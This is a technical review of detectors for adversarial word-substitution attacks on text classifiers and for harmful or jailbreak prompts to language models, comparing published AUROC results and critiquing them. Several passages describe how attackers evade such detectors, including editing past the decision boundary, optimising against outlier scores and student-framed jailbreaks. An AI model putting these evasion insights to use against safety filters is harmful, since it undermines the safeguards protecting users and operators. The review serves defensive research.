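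The success rates above fit this diagnosis. TF-adjusted finds replacement words the same way TextFooler does but has stricter similarity limits for words and sentences. On IMDB, the stricter limits cut the success rate from 99% to 11%. So for most reviews that TextFooler could get misclassified, TF-adjusted found no edit that met the limits and still changed the classifier's prediction.

The drop of 88 percentage points is not the share of edits that changed what the review said, because a strict check can reject edits that preserve the meaning and accept edits that reverse it. The drop does suggest that many successes in attack benchmarks depend on a lenient check. Some of these edits are also clumsy enough for a reader to notice, such as "a opportunities", so a detector could score well on such a benchmark by recognising bad English.

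### What the target classifier's own features reveal

The similarity check limits how far an edit can move the sentence encoder's vector, but the target classifier computes its own vector. A typical classifier's last step is a linear function of that vector, so an attack can change the label only if it moves the vector across the boundary between two classes. This can happen even when a general encoder's vector barely moves.

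The movement also tends to end in an unusual place. Standard attack programs stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the edited text just past the boundary. Suppose that, along one direction, positive reviews centre on 5 and negative ones on −5, with a standard deviation of 1 and a boundary at 0. A complaint that an attacker has moved from −5 to 0.5 now counts as positive, but it is 4.5 standard deviations from the centre of the positive reviews. (These numbers are invented.)

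Edits that mislead one classifier may not mislead another. Liu and colleagues created word substitutions that fooled a particular BERT model on every edited IMDB review. RoBERTa labelled 87% of the same edited reviews correctly, and a second BERT model, trained with a different random seed, labelled 70% correctly. On back-translated reviews, none of the four other classifiers labelled more than 33% correctly. Rewording a whole text may exploit a weakness that all these models share, or it may have changed the sentiment of some reviews.

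### Robust density estimation

Yoo and colleagues developed robust density estimation, a detector that measures how unusual a text's vector is compared with those of the classifier's training texts. It needs no examples of attacks. The vector comes from the classifier's last attention layer and has 768 entries. Two problems make it unreliable to simply fit a Gaussian to the vectors of each class and use the Mahalanobis distance.

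One problem is that the vectors hardly vary in some directions. Yoo and colleagues found estimated variances as low as about 10⁻¹², a standard deviation of one millionth. In such a direction, an error of 0.001 in the estimated mean amounts to 1,000 standard deviations. They therefore compressed the vectors to 100 numbers with kernel principal component analysis. This method works from the similarities between pairs of texts, exp(−γ‖*z* − *z*′‖²), so it can also follow curved patterns. The table of pairwise similarities takes up a lot of memory, so they fitted the method on a sample of 8,000 training texts.

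A few odd training texts can also distort the mean and covariance. The minimum covariance determinant method therefore estimates the Gaussian from only some of the texts, by default slightly more than half. It looks for the subset whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which means the subset that fits into the smallest ellipsoid. With a single coordinate, this is the subset with the smallest variance. For example, the mean of 0, 2, 3, 4 and 51 is 12, but the subset of three with the smallest variance is 2, 3 and 4, whose mean is 3.

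A new text gets a likelihood under the Gaussian of the class that the classifier predicts for it, and the detector flags the text if the likelihood is low. These are the AUROCs on IMDB with BERT as the target:

| Outlier score | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How poorly GPT-2 predicts the text | 0.769 | 0.717 | 0.673 | 0.679 |
| Word frequency (Mozes and colleagues) | 0.871 | 0.908 | 0.709 | 0.784 |
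| Ordinary Gaussian | 0.945 | 0.924 | 0.937 | 0.953 |
| Gaussian after kernel compression | 0.968 | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.977 | 0.952 | 0.969 | 0.987 |

TF-adjusted, in the last column, makes the subtlest edits of the four attacks. The scores based on GPT-2 and word frequency do worse on it than on TextFooler, but the scores based on the classifier's features do slightly better, so those must be detecting something other than bad English.

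Robust density estimation had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. On IMDB, most of its improvement over an ordinary Gaussian came from the kernel compression, and discarding odd texts added at most about one point. The whole method helped far more on Yelp reviews, where it raised the AUROC from 0.665 to 0.964 for TextFooler attacks on BERT.

Attacks on short texts were harder to detect. On the short film reviews of SST-2, the AUROC against TextFooler was 0.877. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary texts, the detector caught 96.6% of the texts TextFooler edited on IMDB and 66.1% on SST-2. At this threshold, if 1% of IMDB reviews were attacks, only 9% of the flagged reviews would be attacks.

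The main tests include only edits that fooled the classifier. When Yoo and colleagues added failed attempts to the texts that the detector should catch, detection performance fell sharply for BAE and TF-adjusted, two attacks that often fail. Some failed attempts are almost identical to the original text. Missing them does little harm if the aim is to protect the classifier's accuracy, but more if it is to identify attackers.

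### Distances in several models

Liu and colleagues also look for texts that are out of place in their predicted class, but they measure this using four models, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART. In each model, their detector finds the closest training text with the same predicted label and records the Euclidean distance to it. A logistic regression classifier then uses the four distances to predict whether the text has been edited. Unlike robust density estimation, this method needs attacked texts for training. Liu and colleagues trained the detector on 80% of their ordinary and attacked texts and tested it on the rest.

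They also adapted a measure from image research called local intrinsic dimensionality. If *r*ᵢ is the distance from a text to its *i*-th closest neighbour, the estimate is

LID = −( (1/*k*) Σᵢ ln(*r*ᵢ/*r*ₖ) )⁻¹

The estimate is 3.3 for three neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and 19 for three at distances 0.9, 0.95 and 1. A high value means that the neighbours all lie at about the same distance. The detector computes one estimate for each of BERT's 12 layers and again feeds them to a logistic regression classifier.

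The table shows the accuracy of both methods and two earlier ones on IMDB and on the inference pairs of MultiNLI. DISP is a trained model that finds and repairs altered words. Half the test texts were ordinary, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Detector | IMDB, characters | IMDB, words | IMDB, phrases | MultiNLI, characters | MultiNLI, words | MultiNLI, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
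| DISP | 89.4% | 77.1% | – | 75.0% | 61.4% | – |
| Word frequency | – | 79.6% | – | – | 61.3% | – |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 91.4% | 84.1% | 90.9% | 73.3% | 58.5% | 61.5% |
| Multi-model method | 91.9% | 75.6% | 95.1% | 70.2% | 63.2% | 68.1% |

The paper claims that both new methods beat the earlier ones on word-level attacks, but its results contradict this. The multi-model method came last on IMDB word substitutions. On MultiNLI word substitutions, local intrinsic dimensionality came last and no method got far above chance. Liu and colleagues point out that these test texts come from different sources than the training texts, so ordinary texts can also lie far from their neighbours.

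On IMDB word substitutions, using all four models barely improved on using BERT alone. BERT's distance gave 75.4%, compared with 75.6% for all four, while each of the other models alone gave between 60% and 69%. The attack targeted a BERT model, so this fits the idea that the attack's trace is clearest in the target's own features. On MultiNLI, however, BERT was no better than the others.

### Adversarial and out-of-domain text in the same network

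Chiang and Lee compared adversarial and out-of-domain text inside the same BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, which were fine-tuned on IMDB, SST-2 or AG News. They took the adversarial edits from the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues. In each of the 12 layers, they measured how well the Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean separated unusual texts from ordinary ones.

Out-of-domain text was already distinguishable in the first layer. Layer 2 gave the best results overall, with an AUROC of about 0.85 even for the hardest pair of datasets. In some cases the difference shrank in later layers. Adversarial text, by contrast, looked ordinary through the first nine layers and abruptly became distinguishable only in the last three. In the last layer, the AUROC was usually at least 0.8 for TextFooler and PWWS and at least 0.7 for BAE.

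This pattern makes sense because the attacks replaced fewer than a quarter of the words. An edited review still has the vocabulary, length and style of a review, and the early layers largely reflect such properties. The edit has to affect the final layers, because those determine the label. A detector that uses only early layers would therefore miss most word substitutions, even if it recognises text from other sources well.

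Chiang and Lee found that low classifier confidence is an even simpler sign of an attack. On IMDB with BERT, the highest label probability separated adversarial from ordinary text with an AUROC of 0.98 for TextFooler and PWWS and 0.97 for BAE, but only 0.82 for TF-adjusted. The choice of ordinary texts may partly explain the lower figure. Most were the originals of other successful attacks, and the classifier was probably already unsure about any review that an attack as restricted as TF-adjusted could make it misclassify.

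They combined the two findings into a two-step detector. It rejects a text as out-of-domain if its layer-2 vector is unusual, and otherwise flags it as adversarial if the classifier's confidence is low. They set both thresholds using only ordinary text, so that each step would flag about 5% of it. The BERT version sorted texts into ordinary, adversarial and out-of-domain with 63% to 91% accuracy when IMDB was the ordinary text, but only 53% to 82% with AG News. Guessing would be about 33% accurate.

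### Masking words to test stability

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measure how much a text's embedding shifts when one word is hidden, rather than where the embedding lies. They assume that adversarial texts sit near a decision boundary, where small changes to the input have large effects, so hiding a word should shift an adversarial text's embedding more than an ordinary text's.

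The embedding is the average of the token vectors in the target classifier's last layer. The method ranks the words by importance, usually by how strongly the classifier's loss responds to small changes in each word's input vector. It then replaces each of the 20 most important words with a mask token, one at a time, and computes

*s*ₖ = 1 − cos(*e*, *e*ₖ)

where *e* is the embedding of the full text and *e*ₖ the embedding with word *k* masked. A small neural network reads the importance and sensitivity of the masked words, in the order of the text, and classifies the text as ordinary or adversarial. Tuck and Verma trained this network on labelled examples of both.

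Masking an important word moved the embedding by 0.014 on average in ordinary texts and 0.028 in adversarial ones. The ratio of the adversarial shift to the ordinary one averaged 1.93 over 18 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. Masking random words gave almost the same ratio, 1.88, so the instability seems to affect the whole text, not just the words that the attacker replaced.

Choosing the right words still improved detection. Averaging the published accuracies over three datasets and two classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, gives these results:

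| Detector | BERT-Attack (words) | TextFooler (words) | DeepWordBug (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking random words | 71% | 78% | 83% |
| Masking important words | 83% | 89% | 93% |
| TextShield | 81% | 86% | 85% |
| Sharpness of the loss | 85% | 87% | 85% |

TextShield is a group of networks that take several measures of word importance as input, and the sharpness method tests how quickly the classifier's loss rises near a text. Tuck and Verma report an accuracy of over 85% for their method. Its average over all 18 combinations is 88%, but five of the six BERT-Attack results are below 85%, and the lowest is 75.5%. The sharpness method did slightly better than theirs on BERT-Attack.

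Masking five words instead of 50 retained over 98% of the performance, so a detector needs few extra runs of the classifier. The detector also needs access to the classifier's gradients, which developers have for their own models but not for those behind a commercial service.

### Why misspellings behave differently

For word substitutions, Tuck and Verma found that detection improved when the ranking placed the altered words near the top. The rank correlation between detection performance and how high the altered words ranked was 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler. For DeepWordBug's misspellings, it was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. On IMDB, masking random words was enough to detect misspelled reviews with about 93% accuracy.

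Tuck and Verma attribute the difference to another kind of disruption in the embedding but did not test what causes it. A likely cause is how the classifier splits words into tokens. A synonym is normally in the vocabulary and has its own vector, but a misspelling such as "mgnificent" is not, so the tokenizer breaks it into fragments that rarely occur together. Through attention, these fragments can affect the vectors of all the other tokens, so masking almost any word may reveal the disturbance.

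The kind of attack used in training affects how well a detector handles other kinds. When Tuck and Verma trained their detector on misspellings and tested it on BERT-Attack's word substitutions, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, fell from 0.943 to 0.649. When they trained it on word substitutions and tested it on misspellings, the score rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.862. A developer who can train on only one kind of attack would do better to use word substitutions.

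Robust density estimation detected misspellings with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.93, lower than for most word substitutions in texts from the same datasets. A spell checker can catch many misspellings without embeddings, but it will also flag honest customers' typos.

### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows that a detector looks for texts near the boundary can keep editing after the label changes. Yoo and colleagues tested this by continuing the attack until the classifier gave the wrong label a probability above 0.9. On IMDB with BERT as the target, the AUROC of robust density estimation fell from 0.977 to 0.947 against TextFooler and from 0.952 to 0.924 against PWWS. Detectors based on word frequency and GPT-2 improved because the attacker had to change more words. Against PWWS with RoBERTa as the target, word frequency scored higher than robust density estimation,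 with an AUROC of 0.953 compared with 0.920.

The defender can recover some of the lost detection performance. Yoo and colleagues briefly retrained the classifier on 80 known adversarial texts to make it less certain about them. This raised the AUROC against the stronger TextFooler attack from 0.947 to 0.956 for BERT and from 0.929 to 0.945 for RoBERTa.

These attackers knew the general idea of the detector but did not optimise against its score. Yoo and colleagues concede that someone with full access to the model could easily evade detection by repeatedly lowering that score. They did not run that attack, but approximated it by editing texts until the classifier was more confident in the wrong class. These texts evaded the detector but contained more grammatical errors and resembled the originals less. An attack that searched directly for a low outlier score might not have these drawbacks.

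Continued editing would probably weaken Chiang and Lee's confidence score even more, because it raises the classifier's confidence. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have already defeated local intrinsic dimensionality for images, but leave open whether the same can be done for text. Tuck and Verma tested their method on unfamiliar attacks, datasets and classifiers, but not on attackers who try to keep the embedding stable.

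## Harmful prompts as departures from ordinary text

Ganguly and colleagues built T3 on the view that a request for help with a crime will be far from ordinary requests to a language model, even though the person asking has no original text to preserve and can word it freely. A review altered by swapping a few words, by contrast, stays close to ordinary reviews because most of the original text remains.

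### The case for learning only what is safe

Most guardrails are classifiers trained on known attacks. Ganguly and colleagues argue that an attacker needs only one kind of prompt missing from the training data to get past such a classifier, so the defender has to keep adding new kinds. They propose modelling safe use instead, on the grounds that safe prompts occupy a compact region and attacks have to leave it.

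They call this region the typical set, a term from information theory for the outcomes that together hold nearly all the probability. It can exclude the most probable single outcome. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nearly every sequence produced by actual tosses has about 600 heads. A detector based on typicality would flag the all-heads sequence.

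The claim that attacks must fall outside the region of embedding space that ordinary text occupies is more plausible for a jailbreak prompt padded with strange symbols than for a plain question about how to forge a prescription. Ganguly and colleagues treat adversarial prompts, toxic text and off-topic queries as one class, so readers can easily mistake evidence about one kind for evidence about another.

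### How T3 scores a prompt

Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *FORTE* to detect unfamiliar and computer-generated images. T3 replaces the image encoders with three text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and scales every embedding to length 1.

For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every reference text, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, but this one reaches to the *k*-th nearest of the other prompts in the same test batch. With *m* reference texts, the four features are:

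- Precision is 1 if the prompt lies inside at least one reference text's ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference texts' balls that contain the prompt, divided by *km*.
- Recall is the share of reference texts that lie inside the prompt's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the prompt's own ball contains at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the embeddings are points on a line, *k* is 1, and the reference texts lie at 0, 1 and 3. Their balls have radii of 1, 1 and 2. A new prompt at 1.5 is inside the balls around 1 and 3, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/3. If the only other prompt in the batch is at 4, the new prompt's ball has a radius of 2.5 and contains all three reference texts, so recall and coverage are 1. If the batch also has a prompt at 1.6, the radius shrinks to 0.1, so recall and coverage drop to 0, although neither the new prompt nor the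 reference set has changed.

Three encoders with four features each give 12 numbers per prompt. These numbers are partly redundant, because precision is 1 exactly when density is above 0, and coverage is 1 exactly when recall is above 0.

T3 learns which feature values are normal by splitting its safe prompts into two halves, one serving as the reference set and the other as a test batch for which it computes the 12 features. It then fits either a Gaussian mixture (a combination of bell-shaped clusters) or a one-class support vector machine to those features. The main detectors used about 40,000 safe prompts for training, though AUROC reached roughly 0.9 with only 1,000.

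### What the theorem establishes

Ganguly and colleagues prove that if all *n* prompts in a batch come from the same distribution as the reference texts, recall averages *k*/*n* and density averages 1/*m*. For recall, they rank one reference text and the other *n* − 1 prompts in the batch by distance from the new prompt. The reference text is equally likely to take any of the *n* places, so it is among the *k* closest with probability *k*/*n*.

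They also argue that coverage is highest when the two distributions match. Let *r* be the density of safe text at a point divided by the density of the new text there. For large samples with *m* = *n*, they give

average coverage = 1 − average of exp(−*kr*)

If the distributions match, *r* is 1 everywhere, and with *k* = 1 the formula gives 0.632. That is too high. With *k* = 1, coverage is 1 whenever the text closest to the new prompt is a reference text. There are *m* + *n* − 1 equally likely candidates, *m* of them reference texts, so the probability is about 0.5. The derivation treats the amount of safe text in each ball as fixed, when it actually varies at random. Allowing for this variation gives

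average coverage = 1 − average of 1/(1 + *r*)ᵏ

The conclusion survives, because this quantity is also highest when *r* is 1 everywhere.

But the result concerns averages over a large batch. Suppose half the harmful prompts fall where *r* is 0.5 and half where it is 1.5. With *k* = 1, average coverage falls from 0.5 to 0.467. That difference would be detectable across thousands of prompts from the same source, but a single prompt's coverage is either 0 or 1, and both values are about equally common for harmful and ordinary prompts. The theorem also applies to any change of distribution, so a batch of harmless poems would lower coverage too.

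### Results on toxic text and harmful requests

Ganguly and colleagues presented T3 at the ICLR conference in 2026, and the results here come from their own tests. The table compares the support-vector version with the best of the moderation services and specialised safety models that they tested:

| Benchmark | T3, AUROC | Best service or safety model, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.994 | 0.921 |
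| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 0.971 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 | 0.891 |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 0.862 | 0.837 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 0.889 |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) | 0.759 | 0.883 |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 0.608 | 0.853 |
| XSTest (prompts with alarming words) | 0.580 | 0.842 |

T3 is excellent on toxic text, but it leads on only two of the last six benchmarks, which Ganguly and colleagues describe as adversarial. On BeaverTails and XSTest, it does little better than guessing. The Gaussian-mixture version does better on BeaverTails (0.728) and XSTest (0.679) but still trails the best safety model.

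The XSTest result is difficult to interpret because Ganguly and colleagues don't state which prompts they counted as harmful. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. The error rates they report for XSTest are all multiples of 1/210, so they probably counted 210 prompts as harmful, which matches the size of neither group. If some of those were safe, a good detector should have given them low scores, and the low AUROC would partly reflect correct decisions.

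A similar problem affects WildGuardMix, another collection of prompts. T3 had an AUROC of 0.888 on the part labelled by people, where a prompt counted as harmful if it was labelled harmful or adversarial. A detector therefore scored lower for accepting a harmless request written in the style of an attack.

The published FPR@95 figures also need correcting. Ganguly and colleagues define the measure by the safe prompts wrongly flagged, but their figures for OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse, don't match that definition. The test had 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. The 25.17% reported for the support-vector version matches 151 of the 600 toxic prompts, while no whole number of safe prompts out of 1,500 gives that percentage.

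The F1 scores support the same interpretation. Five of the older detectors scored exactly 0.8333, which is the score for accepting every prompt if safe prompts are the positive class. If toxic prompts were the positive class, flagging every prompt would score 0.444. The figures therefore seem to show the share of harmful texts that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of safe ones.

On this reading, T3's 2.0% on OffensEval means that it misses 2% of offensive tweets when it wrongly flags 5% of safe prompts. At these rates, in the earlier example with 10,000 texts and 100 attacks, it would flag 98 attacks and 495 safe texts, so about 17% of its flags would be correct instead of 32%.

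### Over-refusal, languages and running cost

The same correction changes the evidence on over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Ganguly and colleagues claim that T3 cuts over-refusals by 75%. If their figures measure accepted toxic prompts, every detector in the comparison refuses 5% of harmless prompts, and the detectors differ in how many toxic prompts they accept. On that reading, the support-vector version of T3 accepts 25% of toxic prompts, compared with 15% for LlamaGuard 3 and 44% for DuoGuard, two specialised safety models.

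T3 also had an advantage in this test because it was trained on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. A developer who knows which harmless prompts cause trouble can do the same, but the result doesn't show how a detector trained on general prompts would classify a question about killing a computer process. Adding a language model's written safety analysis to each prompt before embedding lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.858.

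In tests on toxic prompts in 14 languages, T3's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful text differs geometrically from safe text in the same way in every language. But they drew the safe prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and did not test harmless counterparts of the toxic prompts in each language. A detector that flagged everything unlike OpenAssistant would do equally well. To rule this out, they would need to show that T3 accepts a customer's question in Hindi about her account balance while flagging a threat in the same language.

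Their tests on specialised subjects have the same weakness. AUROC was 0.995 for harmful prompts about code and 0.998 for those about human resources, but the safe prompts were general, so the detector may have responded to the prompts' subject rather than to their harmfulness.

T3 is fast for a system with three encoders. On an Nvidia H200 graphics processor, the support-vector version checked a batch of 8 texts in 69 milliseconds and a batch of 64 in 146 milliseconds. DuoGuard took 41 and 108 milliseconds, and MD-Judge, a larger safety model, took over a second for either batch size.

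Ganguly and colleagues also ran T3 while a language model was generating replies, checking each reply about every 20 words so that the system could stop a harmful one partway. Generating replies to 5,000 prompts took 40.3 seconds with the checks and 38.0 without, an increase of 6%. The checks ran mostly while the graphics processor would otherwise have been idle. The language model had only 125 million parameters, and the test did not measure how many harmful replies T3 stopped.

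### Whether harmful requests are unusual

In the same study, Ganguly and colleagues directly tested the premise that harmful prompts lie outside the safe region by computing older outlier scores on embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance work with text unchanged. ViM, which comes from image recognition, combines a classifier's output with a measure of how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions in which ordinary data vary.

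| Benchmark | ViM | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.597 | 0.726 | 0.803 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.403 | 0.536 | 0.672 |
| HarmBench | 0.337 | 0.415 | 0.560 |
| AdvBench | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.425 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.144 | 0.224 | 0.379 |
| BeaverTails | 0.217 | 0.252 | 0.221 |
| XSTest | 0.157 | 0.229 | 0.450 |

An AUROC of 0.144 means that a harmful request scored as more ordinary than a safe prompt about 86% of the time. ViM requires a classifier, which text embeddings don't include, so Ganguly and colleagues trained a substitute on safe texts and synthetic background data. A fault in that substitute could explain ViM's low values, but not those of Mahalanobis distance, which uses no classifier and had an AUROC below 0.5 on five of the six benchmarks of requests and questions.

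Ganguly and colleagues take these results as proof that the older methods are unsuitable. The results are also evidence against the premise that harmful prompts depart from ordinary text, at least for this encoder and this safe set. Offensive tweets lay farther from the safe prompts than other safe prompts did, but most of the harmful requests lay closer to the centre. This may be because harmful requests are often short, grammatical instructions, while the safe prompts include long and messy ones.

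A score that is consistently wrong can still be useful if it is reversed. Reversing ViM's score on MaliciousInstruct would give an AUROC of 0.856, better than T3's 0.759. But a developer with only safe examples cannot tell that the score needs reversing, and reversing it on OffensEval would lower the AUROC from 0.597 to 0.403.

The make-up of the safe set may offer a less damaging explanation. The main text of the study lists three sources, Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, and describes them as free of harmful examples. The appendix adds a fourth, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two replies. Ganguly and colleagues report elsewhere that its "safe" side contains a lot of toxic text. If harmful requests from that collection entered the safe set, other harmful requests would look ordinary. Repeating the tests without hh-rlhf would show how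 much of the effect it causes.

### Harm or a change of source

In most of T3's tests, the harmful texts come from one dataset and the safe texts from others. On OffensEval, the detector must separate offensive tweets from instructions to an assistant. It could do this without recognising offence, because detectors easily separate tweets from other text even when the topics match.

Ganguly and colleagues don't report T3's outlier scores for the inoffensive tweets in the same dataset. This control would show whether T3 responds to the offence or to the fact that the texts are tweets, in which case it would flag the inoffensive ones too.

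Cao and colleagues' TAD-Bench gives a rough idea of how well detection might work when offensive tweets are mixed with ordinary ones, because it includes OLID, the collection behind OffensEval. Its best AUROC on that mix was 0.559, compared with T3's 0.994 against assistant prompts. The gap is too large to ignore, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because TAD-Bench did not include T3 and had few offensive tweets.

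Ganguly and colleagues ran one test in which the safe and harmful text came from the same source. They used the preferred replies in hh-rlhf as safe text and the rejected replies as harmful text. Every method, including T3, had an AUROC of about 0.5. The paired replies often differed by only a phrase or a word, and their cosine similarity was above 0.95. The test may be too hard, since a rejected reply can be harmless and merely less helpful than the preferred one.

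OR-Bench is a fairer test because its safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark and both deal with alarming subjects. The support-vector version of T3 reached an AUROC of 0.934 on it, which is the best evidence that T3 can detect something besides a change of source. The older scores ranged from 0.417 to 0.790, so toxic prompts mostly looked more unusual than harmless ones. DuoGuard reached 0.931 without training on OR-Bench's safe prompts. The two groups of prompts may still differ in style as well as harm.

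### Scores that depend on other prompts

Recall and coverage also depend on which other prompts are in the batch, which is a problem for a chatbot that usually has to judge one message at a time. T3's features come from measures that researchers use to judge whether a collection of generated images resembles a collection of real ones, where a large batch is always available.

A batch full of similar attacks makes each attack easier to detect. If a benchmark adds thousands of offensive tweets to the test batch, each tweet has others close by. Its ball is therefore small and contains no assistant prompts, so its recall and coverage are 0. If the same tweet arrived among ordinary customer messages, its nearest neighbour in the batch might be far away, and its ball could contain many reference texts. In slides about T3, Ganguly and colleagues describe computing the test features on a mixture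 of safe and unfamiliar data, so an attack's score can depend on how many similar attacks are in the mixture.

An ablation test, in which the researchers removed features to measure their effect, shows how much this matters. Across the benchmarks in that test, which included OffensEval and RealToxicityPrompts, the results were:

| Features | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and density only | 0.949–0.967 | 21–35% |
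| Recall and coverage only | 0.985–0.999 | 0.1–3.9% |
| All four | 0.997–1.000 | 0.1–1.6% |

Precision and density, which can be computed without a batch, still separate the texts well as measured by AUROC. The very low error rates come from the two features that use the rest of the batch.

The published definitions leave recall and coverage undefined for a single prompt, because there is no other prompt to set the ball's radius. Ganguly and colleagues don't explain how T3 scores a prompt that arrives alone. When they ran T3 alongside a language model, it processed up to 32 texts at once and used smaller batches when fewer were available.

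Small batches also raise the average recall of ordinary prompts. If T3 learned from two halves of 20,000 safe prompts each, the theorem implies that recall averaged *k*/20,000 during training. In a batch of 32 ordinary prompts, it would average *k*/32, which is 625 times as large. Without an adjustment, ordinary prompts would have recall values that were absent from the detector's training data.

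A developer could avoid both difficulties by drawing each new prompt's ball with a fixed set of held-out safe texts instead of the live batch. A prompt's score would then no longer depend on the other prompts in its batch. But clustering among attacks would no longer help detect them, so the results above couldn't be assumed to hold without new tests.

### The hollow shell of safe embeddings

To support the idea of a typical set, Ganguly and colleagues embedded 10,000 safe instructions from Alpaca and measured each embedding's distance from the mean. The distances were nearly equal, so the embeddings formed something like a shell around the mean, with few near it.

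Data with many independent coordinates form such a shell regardless of what the data represent. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 1,024 dimensions, the squared distance from the mean is a sum of 1,024 random terms. Unusually large and small terms mostly cancel out, so 90% of points lie between about 30.8 and 33.2 from the mean. Embeddings of threats would also form a shell if their coordinates varied in a similar way.

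Scaling embeddings to length 1 has a related effect. For a unit vector *z* and a mean μ, the squared distance is

‖*z* − μ‖² = 1 + ‖μ‖² − 2(*z* · μ)

Only the last term differs between texts. If the mean has a length of 0.6, the squared distance averages 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and it varies little when most texts have a similar cosine with the mean. The Alpaca measurements show that the embeddings behave roughly as high-dimensional geometry predicts. They don't show where harmful prompts lie, because a harmful prompt can be the same distance from the mean as other texts but in a different direction.

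Ganguly and colleagues compared safe and toxic text directly, using 10,000 safe embeddings and 2,000 toxic ones. Straight-line distance from the mean had an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944. But in their appendix, Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.62 to 0.73 on the six toxicity benchmarks. They don't explain the difference, which may come from the choice of safe texts.

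### The developers' replies

Ganguly and colleagues attribute the failure on hh-rlhf to the data rather than the method. They argue that no detector can learn the boundary between safe and harmful text from a safe set that contains harmful text. They add that every safety method depends on its training data, and that supervised classifiers also fail on unfamiliar material. Both points are fair, but they weaken the claim that a developer needs only safe examples, because someone must first decide what counts as harmful and check the examples for it.

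Ganguly and colleagues address the objection that attackers can imitate safe prompts by testing T3 on HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as questions that seem to come from a student. They trained T3 on 1,250 safe prompts from Dolly and tested it on 250 others and 46 HILL prompts. The support-vector version had an AUROC of 0.978. They suggest that harmful intent leaves atypical patterns even in polite questions.

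The test can't confirm that explanation. All 46 attacks came from the same method and entered the test together, so they may have resembled one another. The safe prompts came from a different source, and T3 may have detected the student framing. Testing it on harmless questions with the same framing would show whether it had.

Ganguly and colleagues also tested the older scores with a stronger encoder, which had 8 billion parameters. The scores still did poorly, and the researchers conclude that T3's advantage comes from its method. But T3 also did worse with this encoder. On OffensEval, the support-vector version's AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.901, and its FPR@95 rose from 2% to 40%. The researchers don't explain the drop, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that T3 works well with different encoders.

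For prompts close to the boundary, Ganguly and colleagues recommend using T3 as a fast first filter and passing doubtful cases to a model that can reason about intent. This suits prompts with borderline scores, but a harmful request that looks more ordinary than most safe ones would pass the filter and never reach that model.

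## Comparing prompts with known attacks

A detector can also store examples of attacks and flag any prompt whose embedding is close to one of theirs. It needs no description of ordinary text, so it doesn't flag a customer who writes in verse unless the message resembles an attack. It can also catch harmful requests whose embeddings are close to those of ordinary prompts, which a detector trained only on safe examples would miss. But the developer has to assume that new attacks will resemble old ones in the ways the encoder measures. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* as the hypothesis that malicious intent forms a connected region of the embedding space.

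Suppose the library holds one attack and the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.75. A reworded copy of the attack has a similarity of 0.85, a student's question about how such attacks work has 0.8, and an attack based on a new idea has 0.45. The detector catches the copy, wrongly flags the student and misses the new attack. (These numbers are invented.)

### A stored library of attacks

Alanova and colleagues took their library from Prompt Injection Safety, a public collection of English prompts. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that a language model will process, such as an email. The researchers started with 15,237 prompts labelled unsafe and removed duplicates, malformed entries and very short ones. They kept a prompt if at least one of two safety models also classified it as unsafe, which left 13,811.

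They embedded these with BGE-M3 and scaled every vector to length 1. The score of a new prompt *x* is

*s*(*x*) = max over *c* in *C* of *f*(*x*) · *c*

where *f*(*x*) is the prompt's embedding and *C* is the set of library embeddings. The score is therefore the cosine similarity to the single closest attack. The system blocks the prompt if the score reaches a threshold, which the researchers chose on validation data to catch as many attacks as possible while flagging at most 1% of safe prompts. BGE-M3 is multilingual, so the system can compare a prompt in another language directly with the English library.

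The researchers tested the system on four collections, in English and in machine translation. The table gives the AUROC in English and the share of unsafe prompts caught at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, with translations by Google Translate:

| Collection | AUROC, English | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Safety | 0.83 | 25.6% | 22.2% | 22.8% | 21.1% |
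| Safe Guard Prompt Injection | 0.99 | 91.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% | 82.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.62 or 0.72 | 23.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.62 | 3.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 6.4% |

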